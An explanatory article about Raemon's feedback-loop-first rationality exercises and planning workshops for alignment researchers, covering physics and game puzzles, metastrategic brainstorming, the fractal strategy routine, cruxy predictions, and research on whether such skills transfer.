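# Raemon's planning and metastrategic brainstorming workshops for alignment researchers

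## The aim: feedback loops for work that gives little feedback

Raemon is the online name of Raymond Arnold, who helps run and moderate LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. Arnold has been an organizer in its community since 2011. Between 2023 and early 2025, Raemon developed exercises and short workshops meant to help people who work on AI risk think and plan better. Participants practise on puzzles with known answers, list ways of approaching a problem before they start on it, and compare several plans for their own work. The evidence that this helps is thin, consisting of a handful of workshops, participants' comments about them, and Raemon's own account.

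Many of the intended participants do alignment research, the attempt to make advanced AI systems pursue what people want from them, and others work on AI policy or strategy. In *Rationality Research Report* (2024), Raemon says the aim is to get more and better hours of thinking about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Raemon particularly wants more "serial" research, in which one person has to absorb and connect ten or more years of experience. "Parallel" research goes faster when more people join, but if some important problems are serial, hiring will not solve them, though helping individual researchers think better might. The obvious way to do that is mentorship, but Raemon believes the field has too few mentors, so Raemon looks for skills that people can train without one or learn from experts in other fields.

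A feedback loop is a cycle of acting, seeing the result, and adjusting the next attempt. A commenter on Raemon's *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023), the post that began the project, pointed out that feedback loops differ in speed, in noise and in how much information each round provides. An archer sees within two seconds where the arrow went. A high-frequency trader also gets results fast, but has to separate the signal from a lot of noise. A forecaster may wait months to learn whether one prediction came true.

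Alignment research does badly on all these counts. Raemon wrote that the field's most respected researchers disagreed about which parts of the problem were hard, what counted as progress, and often what good thinking about it would look like. The central question was about something that had never happened before and that people might have to get right on the first try. Researchers could get quicker results by studying existing AI systems, but they disagreed about how much they could learn from those results about later ones. A person in such a field can work for years without learning whether the work was on the right track.

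### The August 2023 proposal

Raemon made a prediction that sounds odd at first: people can learn to think better even about subjects that give poor feedback, provided they learn to invent feedback loops and then put in a lot of practice. Raemon had by then spent twelve years trying to think better and felt some improvement, though nothing "overwhelmingly obviously" so. After a couple of weeks of trials, the approach had five elements:

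1. Deliberate practice. Do hard thinking exercises at the edge of one's ability, in a variety of fields, where the result is plain.
2. Metacognition, which means observing and steering one's own thinking. After finding out the answer, go back over the attempt and ask what would have worked better.
3. Better practice loops. Find or design exercises that lie closer to one's real goals, still have a clear result, and still have something left to teach.
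4. Better real-life loops. Look for the places in one's job where poor reasoning holds things up, and reflect on them more, even though results there come slowly and are hard to read.
5. "Illegible goodness". Try some things that seem helpful for reasons one can't explain. Raemon thought earlier training of this kind had leaned on such things too much, but kept a place for them.

One of the two main maxims is to actually do the practice. The other, which Raemon repeats in large letters, is that "the feedback loop is the primary product". Solving a few dozen physics puzzles is of little direct use, but it should leave people with a routine that keeps improving their thinking afterward. Raemon thought existing rationality training lacked a good feedback loop. Its quick, reliable measures didn't track what people ultimately cared about, and its long-term measures took so long that luck often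 obscured any effect of the training.

Raemon also loosely paraphrases a remark by Romeo Stevens that can be used to test the workshops' whole approach. Stevens's point is that people who practise with a correct picture of what a skill involves often improve astonishingly fast. If they practise hard and don't improve, their picture is wrong and they are "pulling on fake levers".

### Deliberate and purposeful practice

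The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson's term "deliberate practice" does not quite fit what Raemon was doing. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, reserve it for individual training under a well-qualified teacher. The teacher sets a goal that the student can hold in mind and prescribes an exercise that gives immediate feedback, and the student gets gradually closer to the goal through repeated attempts. Their model case is a music academy student, whose teacher draws on methods developed over centuries. They call the same sort of effort without such a teacher purposeful practice, and merely doing the activity, such as playing tennis with friends, naive practice.

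Nobody has a proven method for training alignment researchers, so Raemon's exercises are at best purposeful practice rather than deliberate practice. A participant made this point in *Raemon's Deliberate ("Purposeful?") Practice Club* (2023), and Raemon, who had already come across the distinction, agreed.

This weakens the support the project can draw from research on expertise, which is itself disputed. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) reports a meta-analysis of 88 studies in which practice explained 24% of the variance in performance in games, 5% in education and 1% in the professions. Ericsson and Harwell reply that many of the studies measured neither deliberate nor purposeful practice. When they kept only the results that met their criteria, the share across all fields rose from 14% to 29%, or to 61% after a correction for unreliable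 measurement. The figure for the professions, the closest field to Raemon's case, is discouraging. But all these percentages describe differences between people. Hambrick and colleagues accept that training can produce massive gains within one person, which is what Raemon is after.

Raemon's own results were mixed. By November 2023, Raemon had practiced Downwell, a reflex game in which the player falls down a well and shoots monsters, for a month without reliable improvement. Raemon had watched recordings in slow motion, noted the cause of every injury and drilled subskills one at a time. The game shows players their mistakes almost instantly, so fast feedback was evidently not enough. One suspected cause was fatigue, because Raemon's day job took up the hours when practice might have worked. The physics puzzles went better, though Raemon estimated that a noticeable improvement took 40 hours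 over two weeks.

### From physics puzzles to the day job

Those puzzles came from *Thinking Physics*, a collection of problems that require little formal mathematics. Raemon chose it because it was at hand, and hoped to replace it with something better. The trial had three nested loops.

The innermost loop covers a single puzzle. The solver works on it until 95% confident of the answer, checks the answer, and then asks how they could have solved the puzzle better. They grade the attempt partly on being right, but mainly on having learned something new about how to think. Then they choose the next puzzle, preferring one that promises to teach them a lot. In a slower loop around this one, they ask whether they are getting better at these puzzles in general. In the outermost loop, they ask whether they are getting better at their day job, and which other exercises would help most with it.

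Feedback becomes more relevant but less clear as the task gets closer to the work a person wants to improve at. A puzzle has a right answer, but progress over a series of them is harder to judge because they vary in difficulty. Judging whether someone has become better at designing forum software is close to guesswork.

In reply to a reader's question, Raemon described one way that clear feedback on puzzles could help with work where feedback is vague. People working on a puzzle have hunches about whether a line of thought is useful or a rabbit hole, and the answer later shows which hunches were right. Over many puzzles, people can become calibrated, meaning that their confidence in these hunches comes to match how often they are right. A researcher whose answer is years away has to rely on similar hunches, so the scheme depends on whether a sense trained on physics puzzles still works elsewhere.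 *Transfer Learning in Humans* (2024), a literature review by niplav, found such far transfer difficult to achieve.

Raemon places exercises on a scale from concrete to fuzzy. Memorizing a list of cognitive biases is very concrete and nearly useless for the real goal. *Thinking Physics* is somewhat fuzzier. Raemon's actual job, designing forum software that somehow helps with intellectual progress or existential risk, is at the fuzzy end.

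Earlier trainers had mostly started from goals that were hard to measure. Raemon had observed two such groups, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught thinking skills in four-day workshops, and Leverage Research, which set out to solve psychology as part of a plan for large social change. By Raemon's account, both moved only a step or two from their real goals toward something they could measure, because they feared that a convenient measure would replace the goal. CFAR wanted to produce formidable, clear-thinking people. It seems to have judged its progress by whether participants understood and valued the workshop and whether they went on to do impressive things. Neither measure clearly shows that the training worked, because participants may praise a workshop they simply enjoyed, and an impressive career has many causes.

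Raemon had learned a lot from both groups but was dissatisfied with how their approaches had played out, so Raemon started with getting good at physics puzzles, to prove that one can get good at anything at all. The plan was to work up from there, perhaps to research projects lasting about a week. Raemon changed the plan after the first test workshops, because participants were willing to give a few days, not months, and needed a connection to their own work much sooner. After the puzzles, Raemon asked them what carried over to their jobs, which skills they wished they had there, and what exercise might train those skills. If they couldn't think of an exercise, they could at least build more reflection into the job.

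Raemon came to believe that training works best from both ends at once, and hoped to fill the middle with exercises that are both checkable and relevant. The introduction to *Feedbackloop-First Rationality*, the series of posts that grew out of the proposal, gives an example from the fuzzy side. A person predicts how their own plans will turn out, choosing questions that are cruxes (the answer would change which plan they follow), and learns over time how far to trust those predictions.

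As Raemon understood it, CFAR presented many techniques in one weekend so that each participant might find one to three that helped immediately and leave with a sense that more was possible. By early 2024, Raemon instead wanted to teach one tight cluster of skills over a week or two, followed by weekly practice sessions for six to twelve months. Raemon also declined to help people discover their goals, which had been part of CFAR's work. Some CFAR leaders had promoted rationality for its own sake while plainly hoping that participants would choose to work on AI risk, and Raemon suspected that this hope made it harder for participants to search honestly for their goals.

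### The experiment that Raemon did not run

To find out whether people can train their thinking in general, Raemon sketched a much larger study. It would use difficult problems with checkable answers, drawn from several fields as unlike one another as possible. Each problem would take a person at least a couple of hours and perhaps a couple of days. A large group would work through problems from every field in random order, ideally over a few months. As they worked, participants would predict whether their current approach would succeed. Afterwards they would look at which ways of thinking had led to the answer, and whether the same ones helped in a field they had never studied.

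The main comparison is between people who get a given problem late in the program and those who get it early. The order is random, so a consistent advantage for the late group could not come from easier problems or smarter people. A control group would skip the full program, and Raemon considered giving everyone an IQ test before and after. Other instructors could then test a technique by teaching it to some participants and seeing whether they beat the baseline.

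A commenter asked how anyone could tell whether the training helps in fields with bad feedback when every test comes from a field with good feedback. The design doesn't solve this problem. A positive result would show that people had become better at unfamiliar problems whose solutions somebody already knows. That would be remarkable, given how poorly skills usually transfer, but it would still be a guess that the improvement carries over to alignment research.

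Raemon never ran the study, for reasons given in an update below the post. Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong, wanted its whole team to work on the website after a year and a half of divided efforts. Nobody had volunteered as a cofounder, and the people Raemon most wanted as subjects mostly could not or would not take part full-time. A club replaced the study, with a draft plan of half an hour of practice every other day and a weekly meeting, although Raemon expected a club to take too long to show whether anyone was improving. In a later review of *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, Raemon still called a proper trial the right thing to aspire to, but put other checks first.

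### An objection from early-stage science

The LessWrong user aysja raised a more basic doubt. A feedback loop in the original sense needs a goal, a way to measure the distance from it, and a way to reduce that distance. Engineers usually have all three. In a young science, nobody yet knows what the goal is, and the hard part is finding the right question.

Darwin is aysja's example. When he boarded the Beagle, he assumed, like almost all naturalists of the time, that species were permanent and separately created. He did sometimes use feedback, such as by predicting what rock formations he would find before he reached them, and aysja grants that this may have made him a better observer. But no exercise could have scored his progress toward an idea he did not have. Even after he noticed that species change, he spent about a year and a half working out why, as aysja recounts in another comment.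 He saw within a few months that breeders change animals by selection, but it didn't occur to him that nature could do the selecting until much later, shortly after he read Malthus. In between, he had little he could have shown anyone as progress.

From this aysja concluded that putting feedback first can do harm, because it rewards people for avoiding subjects where progress is hard to show, or for pretending to more clarity than they have. They then formalize too early, replacing a real confusion with the nearest precisely defined concept. aysja thought alignment was especially prone to this because researchers had no agreed, precise definitions of "agency", "optimization" or "deception". A second commenter added that most attempts to practise with tight feedback had used trivial problems, such as simple video games or science that somebody had already worked out. The commenter guessed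 that the skill would carry over mostly to other trivial problems.

Raemon answered that the proposal was about training, and that nobody should choose a research direction because it gives good feedback. Raemon thought the drift aysja feared was already happening. People were neglecting the harder problems and moving into machine-learning work with quick results, because it was easier to show that they were doing something real. The alternative was to follow one's curiosity for months or years and hope that one had good research taste. Raemon wanted a third option, and thought that even the critics would come up with something worth trying if they spent a day thinking about what feedback suits an early science.

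The second commenter then offered a counterexample to the critics' own case: Michael Faraday, who had both excellent feedback loops and an excellent sense of which question to ask next. In the other comment, aysja also praises Faraday, for doing experiments on electricity because they seemed interesting or fun, without working back from a fixed goal. The two descriptions are compatible, because an experimenter who changes one thing and watches what happens gets fast, rich feedback without aiming at anything in particular. Aysja's argument relies on a definition of feedback that includes a target, which Faraday's kind of feedback didn't have.

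So the general charge that attention to feedback is bad for early science looks too strong. The complaint about the exercises is more convincing, because a physics puzzle supplies the question and so gives no practice at finding one. Raemon conceded that such puzzles were inadequate, and said that the approach would have failed if it did not produce much better exercises within six months. Six months later, Raemon had done little on the project apart from sporadic club practice and a recent six-week stretch, so the deadline was a weak test of the approach.

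The distinction between training and research covers the puzzles but not the fourth element, which is to improve the feedback in people's real work. A researcher who does this lets what can be checked shape the research, at least a little. How much that harms the research depends on the check. Privately predicting whether an idea will still look promising next month lets the researcher stay confused, but having to show a result every month would have made Darwin's work harder.

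## Practising on puzzles and brainstorming approaches

The skill Raemon most wanted to learn from the puzzles was metastrategic brainstorming, which means listing many ways of finding an approach, against a timer, before working on the problem itself. Raemon (2024), in *"Metastrategic Brainstorming", a core building-block skill*, recommends it for problems that are both confusing and hard. Such a problem may overwhelm people so much that they give up at once, or they may misjudge what counts as progress and work hard on the wrong part. A participant wrote in *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop* that Raemon considered metastrategic brainstorming about 40–60% of the skill of making better plans.

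### How to brainstorm metastrategies

Raemon explains "metastrategy" with an example from war. Sending cavalry on a surprise attack is a strategy, while inventing a tabletop war game to think the situation through, or asking an adviser, is a metastrategy because it is a way of finding strategies. In intellectual work, solving a particular simpler problem is a strategy, and looking for simpler related problems is a metastrategy. The distinction is not sharp, and Raemon's lists also include taking a nap and breaking the problem into pieces. In practice, the important rule is that nobody works on the problem itself until the timer goes off.

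Raemon starts brainstorming on sitting down to a problem that is plainly hard, on starting to feel stuck or annoyed, or on noticing that the first plan to come to mind has become the plan. The problem should also look likely to take at least 30 minutes, so that a few minutes of brainstorming are worth spending. Raemon then follows seven steps:

1. Open a document to write in.
2. Ask "what are my goals?" and write down the answer, including every goal if there are several.
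3. Set a timer for 5 to 10 minutes and list only metastrategies.
4. Look through the list for one that seems at least reasonably promising.
5. If there is one, try it.
6. If not, brainstorm more. Taking a break, napping and asking a friend for help all count.
7. After solving the problem, note which strategies and metastrategies led there, preferably somewhere easy to find again.

People need to set an actual timer, partly because it takes a few minutes to stop thinking about the problem itself. A confused person's usual way of thinking may also be what is holding them up, in which case more of it won't help. Raemon advises mixing different kinds of ideas, such as simplifying the problem, going for a walk and talking to someone. It often helps to try about three plans briefly before committing to one.

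Raemon used the method to get unstuck while writing the post that explains it. The two goals were to write quickly and to convey a fairly deep skill. Raemon set a timer for six minutes and listed ideas, mostly by recalling what had helped with writer's block before. When the ideas ran out, Raemon asked what would be missing if it were really important to keep going, and what would make the post ten times more impactful. The two ideas that stood out conflicted slightly, and neither seemed likely to work fast enough to finish the post in one sitting. Raemon allowed one more minute and thought of first outlining what the finished post must contain, which was simpler and seemed doable.

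Any writing guide would suggest an outline, and Raemon already knew many cures for writer's block, but a beginner facing an unfamiliar problem has less to recall. Raemon admitted that coming up with strategies still had "something magical-feeling" about it, and hoped that exercises would teach it. One suggestion for people who run out of ideas is to write down a few bad ones, which often leads to better ones. Raemon learned this from the Babble challenges, LessWrong exercises that ask for 50 ways of doing something.

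### The practice problems

The best practice problems feel really hard, and the person has no ready method for solving them. Raemon used several kinds, which train different things.

*Thinking Physics* trains people to tell a good guess from real understanding. *Exercise: Solve "Thinking Physics"* (2023) treats 95% confidence as a rough sign that no major confusion remains. Solvers write down a probability for each of the multiple-choice answers, because otherwise it is too easy to look at the solution and feel that they more or less knew it. They may not use the internet or get help, except from a partner who has also just started on the problem. Pairs can spend 20 minutes thinking alone, 20 thinking together and 20 discussing how they could have thought better.

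GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions for which participants must also find and judge information in an unfamiliar field. They again aim for 95% confidence. They may use the internet but not language models, partly because using a model feels like cheating and partly because people who download the questions agree not to leak them to models. Raemon prefers to set no time limit, but workshop participants get an hour and a half or two hours, which is too short for some.

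*Exercise: Planmaking, Surprise Anticipation, and "Baba is You"* (2024) uses the puzzle game *Baba Is You* to train people to plan without experimenting. The rules of each level are written on the board in blocks of words, which players can push around to change the rules. Players plan the whole solution before making any moves. They study the screen, guess how unfamiliar objects behave, and write their plan as a series of steps. For each step, they estimate how likely it is to go as expected and ask what might happen instead. If another outcome seems more likely, they change the plan. A player who gets stuck sets a 10-minute timer and tries to list at least ten strategies. Once the plan is ready, players make their moves, and after three serious failures they may play the level however they like. The exercise takes two to three hours.

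Raemon intends the exercise partly for people who might otherwise avoid theoretical alignment research because it lacks feedback. It lets them practise getting as much information as possible when feedback is terrible. A commenter explained that this game suits the purpose unusually well because players can see the whole level and plan in detail, but can still be surprised because they don't know all the rules. Most puzzle video games rely more on exploration.

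The choice of level matters too. At one workshop, a participant retried a level they had failed to solve before, struggled with it for two hours, then looked up the solution and felt they could never have found it. Raemon later built a first level for people new to the game and chose other levels for those who had already played it.

In the last task, participants play *Luck Be a Landlord* for the first time. In this game, the player adds symbols to a slot machine to earn the rent. Participants have to spell out their assumptions from the start, whereas people usually play a new game once or twice before they think about how it works. They spend five minutes on each of the first three turns making as many predictions as they can, and in the next three turns they try to compare their options with rough numbers. The predictions are practice for making predictions about their own plans.

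### "How could I have thought that faster?"

Work on every puzzle ends with players asking how they could have reached the key idea sooner. Raemon later made this question into a separate exercise called "Think It Faster". In the 10-minute review for *Baba Is You*, players look for the points where their thinking changed direction and consider this question. They then put the key idea in general terms and ask where else it might apply.

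One player, for example, solved two *Baba Is You* levels with the first plan they carried out for each, but only after discarding many others. Looking back, they noticed that they had often settled the beginning and end of a plan, then spent a long time trying to work out the middle. Those plans turned out to be impossible, so it would have been faster to drop them and look for a different approach.

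This lesson is useful for *Baba Is You* but may be a bad one for research, where the missing middle is sometimes the problem worth solving. The review gives people a guess about how to think, and they still have to find out where it applies.

For failures in real research, Raemon uses a similar method from business, the "5 Whys", which involves asking why something went wrong, then why that happened, and so on. In *Rationality Research Report*, Raemon recommends asking a sixth or seventh why, because the first five tend not to reach the mistake in reasoning.

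### What the practice cost and which skills recurred

Raemon spent 40 hours on physics puzzles before noticing an improvement, working about five hours a day and being useless in the evenings. Getting noticeably better at a video game took 30 to 50 hours over several months. Because this took so much time and effort, Raemon looked for skills that "just click" without dozens of hours of practice.

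The measured gain from the physics puzzles was small. Raemon aimed to get all five questions right in a final test and got four. This looks like progress, since Raemon had started out wrong more often than right, but someone who is right half the time would get at least four right on about 19% of such tests.

*Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice* (2024) describes the skills that Raemon kept finding useful, both on puzzles and at work. Raemon was somewhat reluctant to share them, because Raemon thought that discovering them unaided had been part of the training. The first is taking breaks. Raemon found that telling workshop participants to take a nap was some of the most useful advice they got. People who can't sleep can lie down in a dark room and keep turning the problem over in their minds.

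A second skill is noticing when a problem is too big to hold in one's head and finding a tool to keep track of it. One physics puzzle involved three dimensions, one of which was time, and ordinary drawings didn't help. Raemon drew each moment on a separate sheet of translucent paper and stacked the sheets. For other problems, a spreadsheet often works.

Patience was harder, and Raemon claimed no great skill at it. Confused people feel an urge to pick an answer and get moving. At first Raemon gave in to this urge, checking the solution to a physics puzzle after feeling fairly sure and running out of ideas. Then Raemon understood one puzzle so clearly that any other answer would have been a surprise. After that, Raemon still made mistakes but could tell which parts of an explanation were vague. This skill may be the most valuable lesson from the physics puzzles, because researchers with no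 answer key could use it to decide whether to keep thinking.

Raemon learned to reason back from the goal by playing *Baba Is You*. It was easy to waste time on whatever was within reach, most of which was irrelevant to the solution. It worked better to ask what the last stages of a win must look like, and then what must come just before them. Raemon thinks a startup founder can often just follow what seems promising, but that only a narrow range of outcomes would count as success against existential risk. For such a goal, Raemon suggests imagining at least one success in concrete detail and connecting it, step by step, to what one has now. Raemon more often uses a simpler habit, stopping to ask "what is my goal?"

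### Where the exercises go wrong

Some people told Raemon that the written brainstorming felt rigid. Raemon thought some of them would benefit from learning to write their thoughts down, because people who can't do so lack a way to extend their memory. But Raemon agreed that writing isn't always the right approach.

A commenter pointed out that brainstorming is only one metastrategy. It helped them when they had many ideas and didn't know where to start. At other times they did better by walking with the problem loosely in mind, talking to a friend or looking through a list of methods they already had. Raemon accepted this and considered adding a caveat. The comment separates noticing that one needs a new approach from choosing how to look for it. The seven steps combine the two, but the noticing seems more generally useful.

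A different weakness of games is that players can do well by guessing what the designer had in mind. Another commenter listed some tricks of this kind. For example, players tend to overrate critical hits because they are flashy, and to underrate healing, so a designer who shares these biases will leave healing too strong. The commenter expected such tricks to largely determine who does best among first-time players of *Luck Be a Landlord*, but to be little use outside games. Playing each game only once makes the problem worse, because players have to guess what they would otherwise learn by trying.

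Raemon answered that people should play many different games and mix in real tasks. The commenter thought real tasks would help, but that more games would help only a little because the same tricks work in many of them. The same problem can arise with physics puzzles. No designer balanced the laws of physics, but someone wrote the puzzles, and the hardest version of Raemon's physics challenge, which asks for a complete method for solving the book, explicitly allows guessing at the author's psychology.

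Some people objected to planning a *Baba Is You* level without touching it, saying that nobody would do research that way. One critic thought the exercise's difficulty showed instead that people should try to avoid having to solve a complex problem at the first attempt. Raemon largely agreed that real plans need room for experiments and changes of direction, but still wanted researchers to have a concrete picture of how their work might help with the hard parts of alignment. The exercise suits that more modest goal, as long as players don't conclude that trying things out is cheating.

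### Does the training carry over?

Practice seems to improve skill at an activity more than simply doing the activity does. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal* (2026) followed 44,213 players on Chess.com, who spent more than 90% of their time playing games. Activities that resembled deliberate practice were associated with 3.61 times as much improvement for the time spent. But the players were training in chess to get better at chess, while Raemon's puzzles are meant to help with something other than puzzles.

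A commenter on *Rationality Research Report* argued that general methods probably won't help much. People in many fields break a skill into subskills, for example, but someone who follows a short general recipe for doing this in an unfamiliar field gets too many options and can't tell which to discard. The commenter guessed that about 95% of a working method is knowledge of the particular field, so improving the general part soon stops helping much. The history of science seemed to the commenter to fit this view, because most discoverers happened to be interested in the right thing and many were badly wrong about other things. Good general principles might prevent gross errors without making strong researchers much stronger.

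Raemon agreed that science normally works like this, but thought it would be too slow for AI risk. It also wasn't obvious whether people should learn machine learning, mathematical proofs or geopolitics, so they needed some general skill to choose. That is a good reason to want such skills, but not evidence that anyone can teach them. Raemon conceded that when a field is well understood, studying it directly probably helps sooner. After a freelance videographer had seriously tried and failed to devise thinking exercises that would help with marketing, Raemon suggested that studying filmmaking might be better.

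Research on far transfer mostly favours the critics. Sala and Gobet (2017) observe in *Far Transfer* that educators still commonly use programs meant to raise general ability and so help with many subjects. *Wishful thinking about far transfer* summarizes a review of far transfer from creativity training, chess, programming, music and Latin, which found that better research showed less evidence of transfer. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, warn against reducing a century of studies to one figure. They classify the studies along nine dimensions and conclude that the evidence for transfer is substantial under some conditions, while other important conditions remain untested.

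Raemon commissioned niplav's review, *Transfer Learning in Humans*, to find out what works. In about 20 hours, niplav looked at 50 papers and read ten of them, plus a fifth of a book. The most encouraging result came from training in which people seek out mistakes and reflect on them. In a meta-analysis of 2,183 people learning software tools or programming languages, people trained this way did better than those trained to avoid errors, by 0.44 standard deviations overall and by 0.8 when they had to adapt what they had learned to a new situation. The stronger results appeared only when people could clearly see that they had made an error. Long courses also helped somewhat. In a trial with 895 Venezuelan pupils, a year of lessons in decision-making, four days a week, raised scores on three intelligence tests by 0.11 to 0.43 standard deviations.

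Raemon's puzzles resemble the first kind of training because they are hard, mistakes are obvious, and solvers examine those mistakes. But two software tasks have much more in common than a physics puzzle and alignment research do, and few workshop participants will practise for a year. The review also offers little hope that calibrated hunches will carry over from puzzles to research. It quotes Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, who write in *Superforecasting* that becoming well calibrated at bidding in bridge improves other kinds of forecasting little or not at all. niplav could not find broader research on the question.

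Raemon called doubts about skill transfer one of the strongest objections to the project and did not claim that the evidence supported the project. Some things in the literature seemed to work, but the experiments Raemon would have expected to succeed were expensive, and hardly anyone had run them. Raemon's narrower claim is that practice can help without making people better at everything, because some skills, such as noticing that one is confused or is flinching from an inconvenient thought, are useful in many fields. Raemon compares these skills to arithmetic, which doesn't improve unrelated skills but can be used wherever it applies, provided people also practise noticing where that is.

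Another commenter on *Rationality Research Report* cited studies of children who sell goods in markets, which make the comparison less reassuring. In Recife, Brazil, young vendors got 99% of their sums right at work but only 74% of the same sums on paper. A later study in *Nature* surveyed 1,436 working children in Kolkata and Delhi, nearly all of whom handled complex calculations well at work. They could not solve equally hard or easier sums in the abstract form that schools use. Schoolchildren had trouble with market problems instead, and only 1% solved one that more than a third of the working children could do.

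The market children knew their arithmetic well, but it didn't carry over to the same sums in a different format. This counts against the argument that deep knowledge would transfer, and that laboratory subjects fail because they have studied the first task for only 20 minutes or so. A habit learned on *Baba Is You* may well fail to appear when a researcher needs it.

To help the new habits carry over, Raemon follows every set of puzzles with practice on real life, for instance by asking which habits apply to the coming week. This is the most defensible part of the scheme because it trains that transfer directly. It also raises the question of why people need the puzzles. A commenter compared them to lifting weights, and preferred to stay strong by doing useful things that take strength. Puzzles make most sense for people who can't tell from their own work when they are wrong, which is the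 situation Raemon had in mind.

Raemon also argues that the best amount of time to spend practising thinking is surely more than zero. That is easy to accept, but it doesn't justify 40 hours of physics puzzles. Researchers could spend the same hours learning machine learning, as Raemon acknowledged, or carefully reviewing their past decisions, and nobody has compared the results.

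## Comparing plans at several levels and time scales

In early 2024, Raemon identified a skill that might not take dozens of hours of practice, which was finding and switching to a "10x plan". Such a plan is about ten times as valuable as what a person would do by default. Plans here include choosing a research direction, launching a product or going back to school.

The change began with Raemon's own plans. MATS, a program that matches junior alignment researchers with mentors, was coming to the event center where Raemon worked, and Raemon meant to try the physics exercises on its participants. In later years this might grow into a "cognitive boot camp" of up to three months. In a comment on *"Fractal Strategy" workshop report* (2024), Raemon recalls a colleague's doubts that deep habits of thought are very hard to teach and that a three-month program could take a year or two to develop.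 Raemon disagreed, but reasoned that someone who believes people could plan far better ought to be able to do it too. Raemon thought for an hour and came up with several alternatives, including helping established researchers with particular weaknesses, finding them assistants or weekly coaches, and working on AI policy. Raemon tried several of these, and the main plan became a short course in a few related skills. This is a fair example of the method, although Raemon invented it and nobody can say whether the new plan was ten times better.

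In *Rationality Research Report*, Raemon gives three reasons for choosing this skill. People with the right background could probably learn it in about a week, some capable people lack it, and it would be useful immediately. These were guesses, and Raemon later reported needing about three weeks to significantly change one of Raemon's own plans.

A tenfold difference between plans is more plausible when the default plan is bad. In *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop*, a participant points out that a plan may do no good at all, or may pursue the wrong intermediate goal and delay everything that depends on it. The participant could think of many past projects in which clearer thinking would have led to ten times the result, but these better paths were visible in hindsight, and the participant accepts that it is very hard to tell in advance which plan is good.

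Raemon also worried that people would leave a planning workshop with some better plans, plan well for a while and then forget about it. The larger aim was therefore to teach the whole OODA loop ("observe, orient, decide, act"), a model of decision-making from military strategy. Raemon had a clear idea of how to improve planning but was confused about how the four steps fit together as a skill. The workshop mostly taught a planning routine, which people were supposed to repeat often enough that it would work like a loop.

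### The fractal strategy routine

Raemon called the routine "fractal strategy", because people repeat it at different levels and on different time scales, but didn't much like the name. It has five steps:

1. Ask "what are my goals?"
2. Come up with two to five plans at each of three levels.
3. Find the cruxes for choosing between the plans.
4. Turn the cruxes into predictions that an observation can settle, and record them.
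5. Check whether there is a cheap way to become less uncertain about a crux.

The plans in the second step come from metastrategic brainstorming. Raemon first wrote that people should have at least two plans "at basically every level of meta", but immediately saw that this was impractical. Three levels seemed manageable: the goal a person is planning for, the wider strategy that makes it worth pursuing, and the tactics for carrying out the plan.

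Raemon's example comes from two weeks before the first full workshop. The natural next task was to arrange the existing material into a schedule. But Raemon was fairly sure that the schedule could wait until the last minute, while some major conceptual problems were still unsolved and needed unhurried thought, so Raemon set aside time for those. This changed what Raemon did first, but not the goal or the wider strategy. Many useful applications of the routine are probably this modest.

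For larger decisions, Raemon wrote a series of prompts that begin far from the current plan. People ask themselves what they would do if they did something radically different, which important problems they are deliberately ignoring, and what they are afraid might turn out to be right. They also try other ways of framing their goal, such as gaining useful information as fast as possible or doing whatever feels wholesome. When something seems impossible, they ask what makes it so hard and whether that obstacle is impossible too, and they repeat this until they reach an obstacle that is only very hard.

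They wait until then to write down strategies that could guide them for months or years, plans that could guide their days for weeks or months, and next actions for each of their two favorite plans. They also ask what early evidence should make them reconsider a plan they don't expect to follow.

### Predictions that could change a decision

Raemon had been practising predictions since 2020 but felt good enough at it for it to matter only about three weeks before writing the workshop report. The trouble was that the easiest things to predict are seldom the most useful. In *Fluent, Cruxy Predictions* (2024), Raemon describes starting with whatever would change the decision, even if it is vague, and then looking for a way to observe it, rather than starting with something easy to observe that is loosely related to the goal.

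Ten days before the workshop, Raemon and a colleague each wrote predictions about it. The colleague asked, for example, whether a participant would set a ten-minute timer to brainstorm strategies in the next six months. Raemon asked whether people would pay enough to support the workshops, whether Raemon's boss would want the project to continue, and whether a cofounder would commit to it. Raemon expected the first workshop to have many problems regardless, so a participant's use of a timer would not have affected the decision to continue. Because willingness to pay would affect that decision, Raemon made it the most important question on the feedback form.

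The colleague thought funding would be fairly easy to get and worried more that the training would have no effect, so the two had different cruxes. The drawback of Raemon's choice is that payment shows only whether people expect the workshop to be valuable, and someone who always asks what matters for the next decision can keep putting off the harder question of whether the training works. Raemon did consider whether a year of work on the methods would produce clear results to be a crux, but a first workshop could not settle that.

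To find useful predictions, Raemon suggests these questions:

- What would I physically observe if Plan A failed?
- What would I observe if Plan A turned out to matter less than I thought?
- What would I observe if Plan B turned out to be far better than Plan A?
- What experiment would tell me most about my plan, even if it were absurdly expensive?

For almost any plan, a person can predict how likely they are to meet a surprise that affects the strategy, and how likely they are to spoil a sound plan with a basic mistake.

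According to Raemon, most of the immediate benefit comes from wording the question, before anyone attaches a probability. People often have an accurate expectation that they haven't consulted, and a concrete question brings it out. Halfway through writing *Fluent, Cruxy Predictions*, Raemon asked what the post was supposed to achieve, realized that few readers were likely to act on it, and then added a direct request that they make a couple of predictions right away. One reader similarly commented that, after making four forecasts about a MATS project, they saw that some of the hoped-for results were unlikely without extra effort.

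In an earlier argument, Raemon claimed that empathy makes people better at their jobs. A colleague, Oliver Habryka, asked whether Elon Musk would do better at his job if he were more empathetic. A bet on this would be hard to settle, but Raemon had a sinking feeling at not knowing which side to take. Raemon looks for this feeling as a sign of a real crux, because one can write many reasonable predictions that don't affect the decision.

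Some important questions are hard to word precisely. For these, Raemon allows a private judgment but sets a high bar, such as "a year from now, I'll think it was pretty clearly correct to have quit". A lower bar makes it easy to answer "maybe, kinda". Making several predictions about the same decision also helps. Someone thinking of leaving a job can ask separately whether they will clearly regret it and whether they will clearly be glad, and the two answers may be inconsistent.

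People record their predictions so that, over the longer term, they become calibrated about their own plans. Raemon uses Fatebook, an app that stores a forecast in a few seconds and sends a reminder when it is time to check. Practising on other questions may not be enough. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (2024) reports that Raemon got good at a calibration game within a couple of hours, but the skill did not transfer very well to questions Raemon cared about.

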